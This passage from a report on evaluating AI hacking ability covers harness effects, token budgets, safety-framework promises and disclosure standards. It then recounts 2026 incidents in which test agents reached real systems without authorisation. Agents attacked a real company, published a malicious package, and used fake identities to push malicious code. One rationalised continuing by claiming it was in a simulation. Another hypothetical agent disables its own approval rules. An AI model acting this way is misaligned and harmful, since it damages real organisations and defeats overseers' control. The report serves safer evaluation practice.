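But a fixed token budget can distort the trend over time as well as individual scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares estimates of the longest cyber task, measured in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly two hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

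The same harness may also suit some models better than others. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, after adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the range of scores between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. That ratio depends on which models and harnesses were compared. One harness may be good enough for a broad ranking, but an average across benchmarks cannot show whether a particular model would cross a danger threshold with a better harness.

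*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) suggests that benchmark designers either test every model in the same harness or run every model in every harness and report how much of the variation in results comes from the model and how much from the harness. The second option is more informative but takes many more runs, since ten models and five harnesses require 50 sets of runs instead of 10.

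An easier compromise is to give every model the same harness with generous limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave every model 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the task. The harness summarised older messages once the context passed 130,000 tokens and accepted up to 999 answers per run. That many answers is realistic for someone attacking a private copy of a program, who can check each one without risk, but less realistic for an intruder on a monitored network.

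### A strong harness for estimating what attackers could do

An evaluation with a strong harness estimates what a capable attacker could achieve with the model. Attackers choose their own harness and have no reason to use a poor one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside groups have reportedly used better harnesses to reveal more hacking ability than developers' tests had measured before release. XBOW's results with GPT-5 may be one example.

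How strong the harness should be in an evaluation depends on the attacker. The AI Security Institute considers an attacker's skill in getting the most from a model, knowledge of the subject, and access to computing power. A lone beginner might download a public coding agent, while a state-backed group could spend months building a harness. An evaluator could report a score for each type of attacker instead of a single maximum.

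The main weakness of this approach is that the score also depends on the evaluator's engineering, so two competent teams could get different results with the same model.

The AI company Reflection tested its model Beam in the public version of its own harness, Mirror, which it had not tuned for security work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls Beam's hacking ability "competent but clearly bounded", though it acknowledges that a stronger harness could raise the score materially. The test is better evidence that Beam is competent than that its ability is bounded, because the limits may come from Mirror rather than the model.

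### Toolkits that do the hard part

Testing a model with a powerful toolkit measures how dangerous the two are together. If attackers can get the same toolkit, the harm to victims is the same whether the model or the toolkit is responsible. But crediting the whole result to the model would be a mistake, and an evaluator could easily have made it with Incalmo.

Riegler and colleagues measured this effect with a very small model of 1.2 billion parameters. They planted nine flaws in a C program of about 550 lines. Their full system, which combined the model with a search for suspicious code patterns, a set of prepared test inputs and a program that detects memory errors, found all nine. When they removed the handmade parts, the model alone could not produce an input that triggered any of the flaws. It pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and classified only one correctly.

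Riegler and colleagues adjusted the system over five versions using the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other software. The contrast between nine and zero is stronger evidence, though only for one small model and one small program. An early version also scored 100% by mistake, because part of it read the answers from comments in the source code.

Running the toolkit without a language model, as Singer and colleagues did with their fixed scripts, helps separate the toolkit's contribution from the model's. Suppose that, in the invented example, a toolkit of ready-made attacks solves 45 of the 50 tasks with the model and 40 with a fixed script. The combination is dangerous, but the model adds only five tasks. Restricting access to the model would then do little to stop someone who has the toolkit.

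Riegler and colleagues conclude that whoever builds a harness should share the duty to assess what it can do. Current European guidance treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness uses none. They acknowledge that criminals would ignore such a duty, and intend it for organisations that publish capability figures or base decisions on them.

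### What developers promise about attackers' resources

In their safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risks, some AI developers already promise to test with realistic attackers in mind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management.

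One criterion was whether a company justified why its elicitation methods were thorough enough to match likely attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75%, and five companies scored 0%. OpenAI described several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantities, so a reader cannot tell whether they meant a weekend's work by one engineer or six months by a team.

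The frameworks were weaker at accounting for improvements made after a model is tested. A new harness can make an old model more dangerous without any change to its weights. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Microsoft and Anthropic received the highest score on this criterion, 50%, while seven companies scored 10% or less. Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less on tracking outside changes, such as the falling cost of elicitation.

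No company scored above 25% for letting third parties review or contribute to its evaluation methods, and none promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

These ratings measure what companies wrote in 2025, and partly reflect the reviewers' judgement. OpenAI's 90% score for its description does not mean that its tests came within 10% of a model's best performance. Vague promises also matter legally. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a company can hardly violate a promise to match attackers' resources if it never says what those resources are.

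### Budgets and safety margins

AISI currently recommends testing at several token budgets and reporting how the score changes. A score that is still rising when the test stops is a lower bound. About 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million.

AISI also roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. Evaluators can use these estimates to spot budgets that are far too small. A limit of 2.5 million tokens, for example, might be enough for an hour-long task but not for a week-long one.

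To avoid paying for useless tokens, AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks. Even then, the limit may come from the harness rather than the model. An agent that keeps losing its notes could stop improving at 20 million tokens, when with better memory it would keep improving.

AISI also describes a measure proposed by Irregular, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If two of ten attempts succeed and each attempt costs $80, the cost per success is $400. Unlike the 20% success rate alone, this figure helps show whether an attack is affordable.

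A safety margin allows for improvements that the evaluator has not found. Stelling and colleagues recommend margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. In the invented example, the developer could act at 40% instead of 60% if better harnesses had raised earlier models' scores by up to 20 points. The first test result, 42%, would then have triggered the safeguards.

Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. A margin based on past models may be too small, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. The margin also should not have to cover mistakes the evaluator could have fixed, so METR's advice to fix simple failures before counting a score is important.

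### What a report should disclose

A reader needs enough detail to judge how hard the evaluator tried. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record of eight parts of a harness, including its memory, permissions and limits on network access. For a hacking evaluation, the most important items are:

- the tools, including any ready-made attacks, and how often the agent used each one;
- the full prompts, since one added sentence greatly improved a small model's results in Project Naptime;
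- the token budget and any limits on turns, time or cost;
- the number of attempts, and whether the main score counts one attempt or the best of several;
- the number of refusals, and which of the developer's safeguards were on;
- the same model's score in a plain, public harness.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, even when its score is well above zero. On Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 65.8% of its 117 runs. It refused 39 of them and solved the challenge in 77 of the other 78. The overall rate describes what a user of that account could expect, but the rate without refusals is closer to what the model can do, unless it mostly refused the harder challenges. Results can also depend on the account. Kassianik and colleagues tested the GPT-5.6 models both before and after OpenAI verified their account, but the test software did not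 record that change.

Some harnesses also change during a run, because agents can edit their own tools and settings. Gertler and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that loosens a test, gives a tool more access and then switches off the approval rule for that tool. A description of the harness written at the start of the run would omit all three changes.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends publishing a "Harness Card" with every score, but acknowledges that this alone may not stop people from choosing a harness that gives the result they want. A developer could pick a weak harness to stay below a safety threshold and a strong one to impress customers. Also testing the model in a public harness would make this easier to notice. Publishing the complete code of a strong attack harness could also help attackers, so an evaluator might describe the harness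 publicly and show the code only to auditors.

### Test agents that reached real systems

To see a model's full ability, evaluators often give it powerful tools and switch off its safeguards. In 2026, several agents tested this way attacked real organisations.

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. All four happened in capture-the-flag challenges from the same outside partner, Irregular. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

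In one challenge, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another challenge, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public repository of Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

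Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operators than a failure of alignment. Mythos 5, for example, had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later revised that view. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attacks were unauthorised. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

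In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an incident in which staff had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

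This incident also shows how internet access can spoil a measurement. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. Later runs could therefore build on earlier ones, but pass@k requires independent runs.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of the isolated environment for an internal evaluation in July and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

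### Containing a well-equipped agent

Telling a model that it has no internet access does not block the connection, and if the statement is false, it can mislead the model about what it is attacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside evaluators to block internet access by default and check the isolation before every evaluation. Prompts should list the permitted targets and actions, and state boundaries as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, but the statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false.

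Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that every challenge has a solution. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. AISI's agents sometimes received a faulty prompt that made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going out of scope, though others misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

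Evaluators should also monitor each run as it happens. AISI discovered its incident when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Reading an agent's reasoning afterwards is less reliable. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour.

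These precautions can conflict with strong elicitation. Real attackers have internet access, so an agent tested without it may score lower than it otherwise could. Evaluators can install useful programs in advance, but they may not foresee everything a capable agent would download. Larger budgets also carry risks. OpenAI found that some agents pursued riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

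The harness can also affect how likely an agent is to leave the permitted area. Gertler and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which running the model with a released product's harness and system prompt, instead of the research set-up, could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold. The result comes from a single evaluation, but if it holds more widely, the set-ups that evaluators use to measure a model's full ability may also be the most likely to produce an incident, so the isolation has to work even when the model ignores its instructions. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for an evaluation instead of granting it by default.
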